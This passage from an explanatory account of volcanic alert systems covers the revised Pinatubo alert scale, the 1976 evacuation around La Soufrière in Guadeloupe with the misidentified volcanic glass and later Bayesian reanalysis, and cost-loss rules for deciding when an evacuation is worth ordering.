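Many people also remembered what Level 5 had meant in 1991. PHIVOLCS was telling people to stay out of only the area within 10 kilometers of the volcano, where few still lived. But one town council ordered villages farther out to evacuate because an eruption like the one on June 12, 1991, would have reached them. A popular radio announcer claimed that PHIVOLCS had said the volcano would erupt within 72 hours, but none of the scale's forecasts used that period. In a second survey, of 130 people living 10 to 20 kilometers from the volcano, Tayag and colleagues found that 8 percent had received an evacuation order that PHIVOLCS had never recommended.

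Punongbayan and colleagues believe that the long stay at Level 5 probably reduced the credibility they had earned. The survey does not really test this. It found that 94 percent knew of the danger by July 14 and that 92 percent responded appropriately, but most only had to stay alert. It also took place within about a month of the announcement, too early to measure the effect of five months at Level 5.

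On December 9, 1992, PHIVOLCS lowered the volcano to Level 2 and brought in a revised table. Levels 1 and 2 stayed almost the same. The upper three changed as follows:

| Level | Signs | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fairly strong unrest, as before | New or renewed eruption possible, probably within days to weeks |
| 4 | Intense unrest, which may now include dome growth or small explosions | Magma at or near the surface; large explosive eruption likely, possible within hours to days |
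| 5 | Hazardous explosive eruption, with pyroclastic flows or an ash column at least 6 km above sea level | Large explosive eruption in progress |

The stand-down periods became longer. Scientists had to wait two weeks before lowering the alert from Level 4 or Level 3. They could lower it from Level 5 to Level 4 once the large explosions had stopped for 12 hours.

The new table fixed the most obvious fault, but it would not have described the 1992 dome very well either. Dome growth now meant Level 4, at which a large explosive eruption is "likely", and nobody on the team had thought one likely that summer. Tayag and colleagues also regretted that the levels still came with no recommended actions. PHIVOLCS changed the level on the revised scale seven times between February 1993 and July 1994, as small episodes of unrest began and ended.

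### A narrow margin

The people who issued the staged warnings at Pinatubo are cautious about treating it as proof that such warnings work, and write that "Pinatubo almost overtook us". They had finished their basic set of instruments, maps and briefings only days before the unrest began to escalate on June 3. They became confident of an eruption on June 6, and the large explosions started six days later. Officials had planned to test the emergency communications on June 8, but events moved too fast.

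Pinatubo's behavior also suited a stepped scale. *FIRE and MUD*, the scientific monograph on the eruption, notes that the clearest signs all came during ten days of steady escalation. On June 2, Richard Hoblitt of USGS had warned colleagues that the scale made no allowance for an eruption with little further notice. If Pinatubo had erupted in the next two days, the alert would still have been at Level 2, with an evacuation zone of 10 kilometers. The explosions of June 12, which occurred in clear weather, convinced most of the remaining skeptics three days before the climax. Newhall is certain that more Aetas would have died if the volcano had gone straight to its largest eruption, because people were still leaving early on June 15.

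The team was also lucky that the eruption was not larger. Fieldwork afterward confirmed that the "worst case" on the map had been too small, because some prehistoric eruptions had produced several times as much material as the one in 1991. Newhall estimates that an eruption of that size could have killed up to several hundred thousand people.

Newhall thinks the magma could also have stalled at any time until the end of May. Even on June 10, the day Clark was evacuated, the scientists gave a "moderate" probability to a scenario in which the dome grew quietly for weeks or years before any large eruption. In 1992 a dome grew with similar earthquakes and no large explosion, although there was much less gas that time. The same outcome in 1991 would have made the evacuation of Clark a very public false alarm. Newhall believes Punongbayan could have lost his job over it, as a Philippine weather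 forecaster had for a smaller mistake.

The decisions of June 1991 were still sound. The scientists had good evidence of magma and knew of no small eruptions in Pinatubo's past, so waiting for certainty would have been reckless. In hindsight, they say they should have worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up the evacuation plans. That is hard to dispute for Pinatubo, but they drew the lesson from a volcano that did erupt. If the magma had stalled in early June, the same team might have concluded that it raised the alarm too soon.

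## Why was part of Guadeloupe evacuated in 1976 for a large eruption that never came?

La Soufrière is a volcano in the south of Basse-Terre, one of the two main islands of Guadeloupe, a French department in the Caribbean. Its last confirmed magmatic eruption was around 1530, about a century before Europeans settled there. The eruptions recorded since then, including a small one in 1956, were all phreatic, or steam-driven. In August 1976, after a year of earthquakes and a month of steam explosions, officials ordered everyone out of the towns around the volcano. The explosions continued until the following March, but no fresh magma reached the surface and nobody died in the eruption.

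Many people had feared something far worse because of Montagne Pelée, a similar volcano on the nearby island of Martinique. In 1902 its pyroclastic flows destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre and killed about 28,000 people.

### A plan with two alert levels

From 1956 to mid-1975, instruments at La Soufrière recorded about 15 earthquakes a month. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) then reports a swarm of 30 in July 1975, another of 296 that November and December, and more than 600 earthquakes every month from March to June 1976. The steam vents on the mountain did not change as the earthquakes increased.

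Michel Feuillard, who ran the island's small volcano observatory, warned the prefect on November 13, 1975, that the unrest could lead to an eruption. The prefect, the French government's chief official in Guadeloupe, asked for a contingency plan the same day. Officials had a draft by January, issued the plan on March 29 and made it public in April. It marked out a danger zone, named reception centers and set two alert levels, the second of which meant evacuating the whole zone.

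Few scientists were alarmed that spring. The Global Volcanism Program's *Soufrière Guadeloupe 1976 eruption*, a collection of monthly reports from the time, lists similar earthquake swarms on Montserrat, St. Kitts and St. Vincent that had ended without an eruption. Haroun Tazieff, head of the volcanology service at the observatory's parent institute in Paris, visited briefly in March. He said afterward that the danger was neither imminent nor certain, but complained that the observatory had too few people and instruments to watch the volcano properly. On April 30, Feuillard said an eruption was probable in July or August if the unrest continued. In May, the French president visited and asked for a policy of zero risk.

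### July 8: 25,000 people leave without an order

At 8:55 a.m. on July 8, La Soufrière exploded for the first time in 20 years. The blast opened a crack about 400 meters long in the summit dome and sent mud down the valleys, and ash left the nearest towns in darkness for at least 20 minutes. About 25,000 people fled, and by noon the area was almost empty. *Les événements de 1976 en Guadeloupe* (De Vanssay, 1979) describes families who lost each other in the rush and sent messages to relatives over the radio all day. Feuillard climbed the mountain alone and reported that the activity was harmless. The prefect, Jean-Claude Aurousseau, did not activate the first alert level.

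The plan therefore had no part in the first evacuation of the crisis. The prefect moved hospital patients and prisoners out of the area over the next two days, but on July 10 he asked everyone else to return to normal life. Almost all of them were home by July 22.

Tazieff had come back on July 13 with a team of chemists and a ton of equipment. Tazieff (1976), in *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière*, gave several reasons for telling people to go home:

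- The ash was old material, with no fresh lava in it.
- The gas that killed plants beside the crack had been no hotter than boiling water, so little of it could have come straight from magma.
- The water spraying from the vents had become much less acidic within four days, going from pH 1.1 to 4.6.
- The earthquakes were about 3 kilometers deep on average. Even if they marked the top of a column of magma, such stiff magma would need months or years to reach the surface.
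- Pyroclastic flows and pumice eruptions had produced less than a quarter of the volcano's deposits.

He also listed his doubts. The earthquakes had not stopped, their meaning was unclear, and the gas contained a fairly high proportion of sulfur. But he assumed that any new eruption would take at least two days to become dangerous, so he thought people could count on about a week of calm, renewed each day as long as nothing changed. He admitted that he had taken a categorical position to get people home quickly.

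### Four days in August

Three more explosions followed in late July. Tazieff told the prefect on July 26 that they only repeated what had happened on July 8, and left for an expedition to Ecuador. He suggested calling John Tomblin, the head of a seismic research unit in Trinidad, if anything new happened. Tomblin arrived on August 3.

On August 12, instruments recorded 347 earthquakes, and scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash. That evening, officials evacuated Matouba, one of the villages closest to the volcano, and part of the town of Saint-Claude. De Vanssay notes that they made these decisions piecemeal, as the situation got worse. The next day Brousse, a Paris professor, arrived with a scientific team that he led and the government had appointed. He agreed with Feuillard and Tomblin that the unrest was serious and that an eruption could be imminent. The prefect first sent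 away the sick and elderly, then everyone whose job did not require them to stay. About 33,600 people had left by the end of August 13.

The volcano was calmer on August 14. But at seven the next morning, Brousse called the scientists and the prefect together. He said he had spent the night thinking and that the ash looked just like the ash that fell before the 1902 eruption of Montagne Pelée. Feuillard and Tomblin joined him in asking for an evacuation. At about 8:40 the prefect put the second alert level into effect and ordered everyone out.

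Buses drove through the streets to pick up people without cars, and boats took 2,500 people away. The remaining 40,000 had left by late evening, without injuries, bringing the total evacuated to about 73,600. Around 2,000 others refused to leave.

Brousse told radio listeners that day that "we are heading for catastrophe". He argued that such an exceptional series of earthquakes must lead to an exceptional explosion. But earthquake swarms had already occurred on neighboring islands without such an explosion, as another would at Rabaul in 1984. His comparison with the ash of 1902 would have been a better argument if it had been based on careful analysis.

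### One chance in eight

Tomblin had put his own view into numbers on August 10. He estimated a probability of 0.25 that magma was present and, if it was, a probability of 0.5 that a large eruption would follow. Multiplied together, as in an event tree, these give the chance of a large eruption:

0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one in eight

On August 16, the day of the strongest earthquake of the crisis, the prefect said there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that nothing would happen. Tomblin's figures implied a 7 in 8 chance that there would be no large eruption.

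The two men may have meant different things. If "nothing" meant no further activity, the prefect was right, because the next steam explosion came five days later. But people who had just fled their homes would surely have taken him to mean the catastrophe Brousse had described. Tomblin had also made his estimate before the reports of fresh glass. Even so, proof of magma would only have raised his 0.25 to 1 and the chance of a large eruption to 0.5, so nothing the scientists knew could justify a figure of 9,999 in 10,000.

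One in eight was alarming enough. The Air Force officers at Clark found a much smaller risk unacceptable in 1991.

### Glass that was mostly clay

According to Hincks and colleagues, the reports of fresh glass were pivotal to how scientists handled the crisis, because the scientists had no other clear evidence of magma. The reported share of glass rose from 40 percent on August 12 to more than 80 percent by the end of the month.

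Most of this "glass" was clumps of clay. Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues (1983), in *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)*, explain that people at the observatory had misidentified it after examining the samples hastily. Real glass made up less than 10 percent of the ash, and it consisted of old fragments that the steam had picked up on its way out. It matched material already lying around the volcano, and Hincks and colleagues trace it to pumice from the eruption of 1530.

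Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States found no fresh glass in ash from an explosion on August 30. On September 19 they reported that the ash of July 8 had contained none either. Claude Allègre, the new director of the Paris institute, told the prefect the next day. The Global Volcanism Program also withdrew the earlier reports.

The evacuation order came only three days after the first report of glass, probably too soon for a careful analysis overseas. Correcting the mistake took five weeks, which is harder to excuse. During that time, tens of thousands of people were living away from home partly because of the mistake.

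### How much warning would a large eruption give?

Tazieff returned on August 29 and told reporters that there was no immediate danger. The next morning he was at the summit with Allègre and other scientists when the volcano exploded. Flying blocks injured four of the party, including Tazieff, but none seriously. In an interview at the hospital, he repeated that there was no immediate danger and said the explosion had reached no farther than a kilometer.

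Sabroux, a volcanologist who witnessed the dispute, recalls in *L'affaire de la Soufrière* that the scientists all agreed the explosions so far were phreatic, or driven by steam. They disagreed about what would come next. Tazieff thought the eruption might well never go beyond steam, while Brousse thought magma was already rising.

A second disagreement, over how much warning a dangerous eruption would give, mattered more for the evacuation. With several days' warning, people could stay at home until the eruption began. Tazieff counted on at least two days, but most of the other scientists feared that the worst explosion would come at or near the start, as on Martinique in 1902.

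The region's history gave some reason to worry. Feuillard and colleagues cite a count of 16 historical eruptions at Caribbean volcanoes that had produced pyroclastic flows in the recent geological past. Five of these eruptions produced such flows again, and in at least two cases devastating flows came less than two days after the eruption began. Beauducel and Besson (2008), in *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)*, give three days as the time needed for a full evacuation. By that estimate, even the two days Tazieff expected would have been too short. The 40,000 people who left on August 15 needed only about 12 hours, but they traveled on good roads in daylight, and many of their neighbors had already gone.

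Later eruptions do not fully support either side. Beauducel and Besson compare La Soufrière with Mount St. Helens, Pinatubo, Unzen in Japan and Soufrière Hills on Montserrat. At all four, steam explosions came before magma, so Tazieff could not safely infer from such explosions that magma would stay underground. But the magma took between about seven weeks and six months to appear, longer than Brousse's warnings suggested. The comparison leaves out volcanoes where steam explosions led to nothing more, so it cannot be used to estimate how often magma follows.

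Brousse and Tomblin left on August 31, and Allègre became Tazieff's main opponent. On September 6, Allègre gave the French minister for overseas territories an alarming report on the volcano. In a letter to Tazieff the same day, Allègre (1976) proposed abolishing Tazieff's volcanology service, which he called skeletal. In October the institute's scientific board dismissed Tazieff as head of its volcano observatories, and he resigned. By then, residents who wanted to know whether their homes were safe were also watching a struggle over who should run French volcanology.

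### Going home in stages

About 18,500 evacuees spent the first night in shelters, mostly schools with too few beds and toilets. Others stayed with relatives or strangers, and de Vanssay describes three weeks of solidarity. The mood changed after September 3, when the island's elected council met with the scientists and decided to extend the evacuation for another month. Host towns wanted their schools back for the new term, farmers struggled to find new land, and arguments between residents and evacuees sometimes ended in fights.

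Officials reopened the danger zone bit by bit:

| Date in 1976 | What changed |
|---|---|
| September 6 | People could enter most of the zone to work from 5:30 a.m. to 6 p.m., but still needed permits for Saint-Claude, Gourbeyre and the town of Basse-Terre |
| September 15 | Vieux-Habitants and parts of Capesterre, both farther from the volcano, reopened day and night |
| October 4 | Trois-Rivières and parts of Gourbeyre also reopened day and night |
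| October 27 | People could enter Baillif, the town of Basse-Terre and lower Saint-Claude by day without a permit |
| December 1 | The last evacuees could return home |

These steps followed a new hazard map and, from late September, evidence against rising magma. But the scientists disagreed. In mid-September, Allègre and a colleague were still telling officials that major events were likely within weeks or months. On October 8 the prefect asked Paris for a group of international experts to review the situation.

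The committee met in Paris from November 15 to 18. Its eight members, chaired by the American geophysicist Frank Press, concluded that a dangerous eruption was unlikely for the time being, though this could change. They suggested that hot rock or partly solid magma had cracked deep under the volcano, letting in groundwater that burst out as steam. They endorsed the August evacuation, recommended that people return and asked for better monitoring. The government announced the end of the evacuation a few hours after the committee released its report.

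Sources differ on how long the evacuation lasted. De Vanssay gives its official length as three and a half months, which fits August 15 to December 1. Hincks and colleagues date its end to December 15, four months after the order, but elsewhere call it a six-month evacuation. Some people stayed away longer because ash was still falling on Saint-Claude and Basse-Terre and they did not want to go back.

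The volcano became active again soon after people returned, exploding nine more times between January 5 and March 1, 1977. The explosion on January 29 was among the largest of the crisis. Officials did not order a new evacuation because they had feared a magma eruption far more than steam explosions.

The evacuation cost about $342 million in 1976 dollars, around 60 percent of Guadeloupe's annual economic output and more than $4,600 per evacuee. These figures exclude uninsured belongings and lost livestock. Whether the evacuation was worth the money depends on the chance of a large eruption and the number of lives at stake.

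### Reworking the evidence with a Bayesian network

Hincks and colleagues used the 1976 observations to estimate how likely an eruption had looked. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which boxes stand for events or conditions and arrows show the links between them. Some boxes represent hidden states that nobody can see directly, such as rising magma. Others represent observations, such as shallow earthquakes. Each box has a table of probabilities that depend on the boxes linked to it, for example the chance of seeing shallow earthquakes when magma is rising and when it is not. Scientists enter what they have observed, and the computer uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely the hidden states are and, from those, the chance of an eruption.

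Unlike an event tree, a Bayesian network can weigh many signs at once, including signs that point in opposite directions.

As an invented example of how the signs combine, suppose the chance that magma is rising starts at Tomblin's 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. Each new sign multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing that sign if magma is rising, divided by the chance of seeing it if magma is not rising.

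| Sign | Chance with rising magma | Chance without | New odds | Probability of rising magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow earthquakes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Report of fresh glass | 0.6 | 0.1 | 12 to 1 | 0.92 |

This multiplication works only if, whether or not magma is rising, one sign does not make another more likely. The last row also depends heavily on the quality of the microscope work. If hurried observers report fresh glass half the time when there is no new magma, the 0.1 becomes 0.5, and the final probability is only 0.71. The report of fresh glass then adds very little to the evidence from the earthquakes and gas.

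The Guadeloupe network had five hidden states, ten kinds of observation and one outcome, which was the type of eruption, if any, within the next three months. The options were no eruption, a phreatic eruption, a magmatic eruption or a magmatic blast, which is a sideways explosion. Little data existed for the probability tables, so seven volcanologists, including some of the paper's authors, supplied the figures over two days in November 2007. For each probability they gave a middle estimate and a low and high value, with a 5 percent chance that the truth lay beyond either end. Hincks and colleagues weighted the experts equally and ran the network 10,000 times with values drawn from the combined ranges.

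According to the network, the chance of a magmatic eruption was almost certainly below 1 percent until early July 1976. From July 9, the middle estimate was about 30 percent. It was slightly lower on August 13, two days before the evacuation order, and peaked at the end of the month. For August 31, the average estimates were about 50 percent for no eruption and 40 percent for a magmatic eruption or blast. Both had wide ranges, so the evidence did not justify confidence in either outcome.

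That undermines both the prefect's near-certainty and Tazieff's confident reassurance. The exact figures are less reliable. The network's estimated probability of a phreatic eruption was only about 0.1, yet La Soufrière had nine steam explosions between September 14 and November 10. Hincks and colleagues acknowledge that the network performed badly here because its forecast didn't account for explosions that had just happened. They also think some of their probabilities are too high, especially for a magmatic blast.

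Hindsight could also have affected the experts' estimates. Hincks and colleagues entered only observations from the time of the crisis, but the seven experts knew that no magmatic eruption had followed, which could have lowered their estimates. They also knew about later research. A 1979 analysis, for example, found earthquakes moving upward beneath La Soufrière, which could have raised their estimates. The network also counted fresh glass as observed on August 31. The experts had to estimate how often such reports are wrong, but they knew, as nobody did in August 1976, that this one had been wrong.

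### Blunder, precaution or failed eruption?

Sabroux considers the affair a blunder. He writes that scientists concealed data, published results they had not checked and refused to withdraw them after they proved false. He credits Léon Steinmetz, who led the scientific team from late September, with shortening the evacuation by publicly admitting mistakes, including his own institute's. Sabroux clearly favors Tazieff's side, but the long delay in correcting the reports of glass supports much of his criticism.

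He also accepts the more serious charge that officials prolonged the evacuation mainly to show Guadeloupeans how helpless they would be without France, but he gives no direct evidence of this motive. The memory of 1902 and the president's request for zero risk explain the officials' caution well enough.

Hincks and colleagues call the decision to evacuate rational and defensible, as the international committee did in 1976. They have the better argument about the order of August 15. Tomblin's estimate of one chance in eight was high for an eruption that might kill thousands, and the scientists could not rule out a sudden start. The president's demand for zero risk also made it hard for the prefect to wait.

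The length of the evacuation is much harder to defend. By September 21, scientists had retracted the reports of glass, and another laboratory had found no sign of new magmatic gas. Tilt measurements showed no convincing sign that magma was making the volcano swell. Yet residents of Basse-Terre town could not officially move back for another ten weeks. Steam explosions and ash were a good reason to keep people away from the summit and the closest villages, but a weaker reason to keep a whole town from sleeping at home.

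Feuillard and colleagues call the crisis a "still-born magmatic eruption". Some earthquake swarms moved upward from about 6 kilometers deep within hours, and changes in the magnetic field also pointed to a source of energy at that depth. They think gas from the magma chamber opened cracks and heated the groundwater, which absorbed the energy and may have prevented a magmatic eruption. In their account, little if any magma left the chamber. The crisis would not count as a failed eruption in Moran and colleagues' stricter sense, because the magma stayed too deep.

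Feuillard had asked for the evacuation and Allègre had defended it, so both had a stake in showing that the danger was real. But other researchers later found that chlorine in the hot springs was consistent with magma at shallow depth, which independently supports Feuillard and Allègre's view. A rival explanation is that minerals sealed off the groundwater and pressure built up, with no change in the magma below. Neither explanation can settle whether the evacuation order was right, because the prefect had to decide without knowing which was true.

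Many Guadeloupeans still consider the evacuation unnecessary. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) reports a widespread belief that officials exaggerated the risk for political reasons. Before the crisis, the authorities were planning to move the banana port from Basse-Terre to Pointe-à-Pitre, the island group's economic capital. The evacuation advanced that plan and left people in Basse-Terre feeling abandoned. The public fight between scientists added to the distrust, because each side presented its view as the truth and said too little about how uncertain everyone was.

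The crisis brought better instruments to the observatory. But in 2008, Beauducel and Besson still listed winning back people's confidence among the observatory's priorities. By then, La Soufrière had been showing signs of unrest again for 16 years.

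## How likely must an eruption be before evacuation is worth its cost?

In August 1976 John Tomblin put the chance of a large eruption at La Soufrière at one in eight. Whether that justified evacuating the nearby towns depended on how much an evacuation would cost and how many lives it would save. The volcanologist Warner Marzocchi and the risk analyst Gordon Woo proposed a way to compare the two in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (2007), using Vesuvius as their example.

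### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an evacuation costs C and the volcano will erupt with probability P. If officials evacuate, they pay C whether or not it erupts. If they do nothing and it erupts, they suffer a loss L that the evacuation would have prevented. Doing nothing therefore costs P × L on average, and evacuating is cheaper when C is less than P × L. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

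P > C / L

L, the loss an evacuation can prevent, consists mainly of lives, because an eruption destroys houses whether or not anyone is inside. If L is 50 times C, the cost of evacuating, officials should evacuate whenever the chance of an eruption is above 2 percent. Officials who followed this rule correctly and always evacuated at just over 2 percent would see about 49 false alarms for every eruption.

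Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, worked out the rule per evacuee. Let N be the number of evacuees, R the cost of moving each one, V the value of a life, and E the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the order if the volcano erupted. Then:

C / L = (N × R) / (N × E × V) = R / (E × V)

N cancels out, so a village and a city have the same threshold if the cost and danger per person are the same. E is usually well below 1, because some people would flee without an order, some would refuse to go, and some would survive at home.

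### Guadeloupe's threshold

The 1976 evacuation moved 73,600 people and cost about $342 million. Purely for illustration, we assume that a large eruption would have killed half of them if they had stayed, and that each life was worth $1 million in 1976 dollars.

L = 0.5 × 73,600 × $1 million = $36.8 billion

C / L = $342 million / $36.8 billion = 0.0093, or about 1 percent

Tomblin's one in eight was more than 13 times as high. Other assumptions move the threshold a long way:

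| Share of evacuees who would have died | Value of a life | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1 million | 0.5% |
| Half | $1 million | 0.9% |
| Half | $200,000 | 4.6% |
| One in ten | $1 million | 4.6% |
| One in ten | $200,000 | 23% |

At Tomblin's estimate, an evacuation would have been worth its cost in every row but the last. At $1 million a life and a one in eight chance, the evacuation was worth its cost if a large eruption would have killed more than about 2,700 people. Montagne Pelée had killed ten times that many in 1902. So the August 15 order is easy to defend with this rule if Tomblin's estimate was roughly right.

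### Ten percent at Vesuvius, one percent in Auckland

For Vesuvius, Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, based the value of a life on an Italian government offer. Families could get €30,000, or about €8,600 a person, to move out of the "red zone" closest to the volcano. A long-term resident's chance of dying in an eruption is roughly 1 percent, so the government was in effect paying about €860,000 for each life saved. They rounded this down to €800,000. They put the cost of a three-month evacuation at €8,000 a person and assumed that 10 percent of residents would owe their lives to it if the volcano erupted. Evacuation is then worth its cost when the probability of an eruption is above 10 percent.

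They also give a threshold of 1 percent for Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic area west of Naples where nobody knows in advance which spot will erupt. The thresholds differ because the one for Vesuvius applies to the chance of an eruption, which might miss nine out of ten residents, while the one for Campi Flegrei applies to the chance that a pyroclastic flow hits a particular square on the map, where it would kill almost everyone. A resident with a 10 percent chance of an eruption and a 10 percent chance of being in its path faces the same 1 percent risk.

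Auckland, a city of 1.6 million people, also stands on a volcanic field. In *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, Wild and colleagues (2023) calculated how high the chance of an eruption hitting a given place there must be before evacuation is worth its cost. They considered evacuations of one and three months and used two values of a life: NZ$4.46 million, from the transport ministry, and NZ$1.8 million, which is 25 times the average yearly output per person. The four resulting thresholds ranged from 0.3 to 2 percent, and the lowest produced the largest evacuation zone.

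Even a correctly drawn evacuation zone leaves some danger outside it. When Wild and colleagues modelled a hypothetical eruption, the expected number of deaths outside the zone on the last day before the eruption was between about 300 and 1,800, depending on where the boundary lay.

### A cost that nobody knows at the start

Officials have to estimate C before they know how long people will be away. The Guadeloupe evacuation officially lasted 108 days and cost about $3.2 million a day, but on August 15 nobody could have known whether it would last closer to a month or a year. If costs rise evenly with time, a month would have cost $95 million and a year almost $1.2 billion. The threshold of about 1 percent would have fallen to 0.3 percent for a month and risen to 3 percent for a year.

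Woo assumed that an unnecessary evacuation typically lasts three months. Emergency managers in Auckland once suggested six months, based on the 1973 eruption of Heimaey, in Iceland. Wild and colleagues point out that the true length is unknown until the unrest is over, and that it is hard to tell when a false alarm has ended. The eruption probability and the evacuation cost must also cover the same period, so a 5 percent chance of an eruption within three months should not be weighed against the cost of a one-week evacuation.

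The daily cost is uncertain too. Marzocchi and Woo estimate it from average output per person. The evacuation on Guadeloupe cost about 60 percent of the island's yearly output, which puts that output at about $570 million, or $1,750 for each of roughly 325,000 inhabitants. By their method, 108 days of evacuation would have cost about $520 a person. The actual cost was more than $4,600 per evacuee, about nine times as much, partly because the evacuation crippled the economy of the island's administrative capital. If costs at Vesuvius exceeded the estimate by the same factor, the threshold for evacuating there would be 90 percent instead of 10.

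### Why the rule favors stages

An evacuation is only one of the things officials can do, and each step has its own cost and its own threshold. Imagine a restless volcano above a town, with each life valued at $1 million (all the figures are invented):

| Step | Cost | Lives saved if the volcano erupts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the summit to hikers | $50,000 | 20 | 0.25% |
| Move 500 hospital patients and frail residents | $5 million | 250 | 2% |
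| Evacuate everyone else | $100 million | 1,000 | 10% |

If the chance of an eruption rises slowly from near zero, officials should close the summit first, then move the patients, and order a full evacuation last. In this example, moving a patient costs twice as much as moving another resident, but patients go earlier because far more of them would die. Marzocchi and Woo also argue for evacuating frail people first, because breathing and heart problems make an eruption more dangerous for them.

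They also list cheap preparations that make sense when the probability of an eruption is low, such as putting emergency services on high alert, commandeering buses and shutting down hazardous plants. Some of these steps save few lives by themselves but make a later evacuation faster, so more people get out in time. This raises E and lowers the threshold for ordering an evacuation.

The rule can also show that a step is never worthwhile. Some volcanologists want the emergency plan for Vesuvius to cover an eruption as large as the one that buried Pompeii in AD 79. Marzocchi and Woo estimate that only about one in ten dangerous eruptions there would be that large, so even if a dangerous eruption were certain, the chance of one that size would be about 10 percent. With their figures, evacuating an outer zone would be worthwhile only if it would save the lives of more than 10 percent of the zone's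 residents in such an eruption, and they think this unlikely. The result depends heavily on the cost estimate.

Once the probability of an eruption reaches the threshold for evacuation, officials may still want to wait for the next bulletin. If the threat then falls, they have avoided an unnecessary evacuation, but if it rises, they have less time to get people out. Marzocchi and Woo calculate that when the threat is equally likely to rise or fall and the threshold is 10 percent, officials should evacuate at once if waiting would leave more than an extra 10 percent of people behind. Their formula treats a rising threat as certain to end in an eruption, so it overstates the case for haste. Even so, waiting carries little risk where people can leave within hours but is dangerous around Naples, where the roads could jam.

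A later version of the rule, by Bebbington and Zitikis (2016), accounts for the time an evacuation takes. For the 1631 eruption of Vesuvius, this lowered the threshold by 13 percent and would have led to an evacuation order six days earlier.

### Who should choose the threshold?

Volcanologists can estimate P and how far pyroclastic flows will travel, but they have no special knowledge of what a life is worth or how much disruption a town should accept. Paolo Papale's 2017 argument against alert levels starts from this division of labor.

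Papale argues that a volcano doesn't change in steps, so the boundaries between alert levels have no scientific meaning and matter only because people act on them. A scientist who raises the level therefore triggers closures or evacuations, even if the official table mentions none, and has in effect made a political decision without a mandate. Vague terms in the definitions, such as "elevated" and "imminent", make this worse because the scientist must also decide when a change is big enough. If observatories published probabilities instead, as Papale wants, elected or appointed officials would choose the thresholds for action, which could still be called alert levels.

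He limits the argument to places where action is expensive, such as cities near volcanoes like Naples and Auckland. He accepts color codes for aviation, because diverting a flight costs so much less than losing an aircraft that even a small chance of ash justifies a diversion. He also accepts simple alert levels where few people live near a volcano.

Marzocchi and Woo observed in eruption exercises for Naples and Auckland that some volcanologists tended to wait for a fairly high probability before calling for an evacuation. A scientist who fears blame for a false alarm may consider a 5 percent chance of a pyroclastic flow too low to act on, while a resident may find that risk intolerable. Nobody can challenge the scientist's threshold unless the scientist states it.

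But the people who have to respond want more than a probability. Potter, Jolly and colleagues (2014), in *Communicating the status of volcanic activity*, describe alert levels as a way to simplify complex information so that people can decide how to respond. Becker and colleagues discussed an imagined crisis at Ruapehu, a New Zealand volcano, with agencies and members of the public. At every stage, participants considered it critical to know, among other things, what the volcano was doing, what people should do about it and where they could find out more. They also complained of information overload, which daily probabilities could easily add to. After Pinatubo, Tayag and colleagues regretted that the alert levels had come without recommended actions.

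Officials can also be slow, as at Rabaul in 1994, when they delayed Stage 3 until the eruption had begun. They could also delay in a system where scientists only supply probabilities.

Officials should probably choose the thresholds and the matching actions before a crisis, and scientists should announce when the volcano has crossed one. Japan comes close to this, although its meteorological agency chooses the thresholds, which are mostly earthquake counts rather than probabilities. Papale considers Japan an even more extreme case than the United States, because the agency's scientists set levels that directly call for public action. But local officials have agreed on those actions beforehand, which answers part of the objection. Even in Italy, where the civil protection department formally sets the alert level, Papale thinks the scientists who advise it still end up weighing social and economic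 consequences.

### Pricing lives and trusting rough numbers

Marzocchi and Woo argue that governments put a price on a life whenever they decide how much to spend on safety, though many people dislike the idea. Such a decision implies a figure even if officials refuse to name one. Taken literally, the French president's request for "zero risk" on Guadeloupe implied that a life has infinite value, so the threshold for evacuation would be zero and Basse-Terre would have to stay empty permanently.

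Officials can calculate the cost per life saved and then ask whether it is too much to pay, which is easier than setting the value of a life in the abstract. With Tomblin's one-in-eight chance and half the evacuees at risk, the evacuation would have saved 4,600 lives on average, at about $74,000 each.

The result still depends on how a life is valued. Valuing it at twenty-five times Guadeloupe's output per person gives only about $44,000. At that value, the actual cost of the evacuation would have exceeded the value of the lives saved, even if a large eruption had been certain and would have killed one in ten evacuees had they stayed. Few people would accept that conclusion, which is a good reason not to tie the value of a life to local income.

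The rule also leaves out harms that are hard to price. Wild and colleagues mention distress, the loss of community and disease in crowded shelters, such as the measles outbreak after Pinatubo. Deaths from such outbreaks should be counted against evacuation. Marzocchi and Woo suggest that giving evacuees food or an allowance lowers the cost and therefore the threshold, but this mostly moves the cost from evacuees to taxpayers. The aid may still save lives by persuading more people to leave.

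According to Woo's *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* (2018), decision-makers in most past crises had only a vague idea of the probability of an eruption, such as "small" or "moderate". Woo suggests estimating probabilities for past crises, including those that ended without an eruption, so that scientists can compare new crises with them.

A rough estimate of the chance of an eruption is enough when it is far from the threshold for evacuation. If Tomblin's estimate was ten times too high, the true chance was 1.25 percent, still just above the 0.9 percent threshold calculated for Guadeloupe. At Clark Air Base in 1991, scientists gave a 3 percent chance of a pyroclastic flow within a year, with an error of at least a factor of ten either way. A threshold of 1 percent falls inside that range, so the rule could not have determined whether the Air Force should evacuate.

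If officials must decide at once, they should use the average of the plausible probabilities. When experts think the chance of an eruption is equally likely to be 2 or 20 percent, the average is 11 percent, so officials with a threshold of 5 percent would evacuate. If they can safely wait a day for better measurements, the gap between 2 and 20 percent is a reason to wait.

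## How often are volcanic alert levels right?

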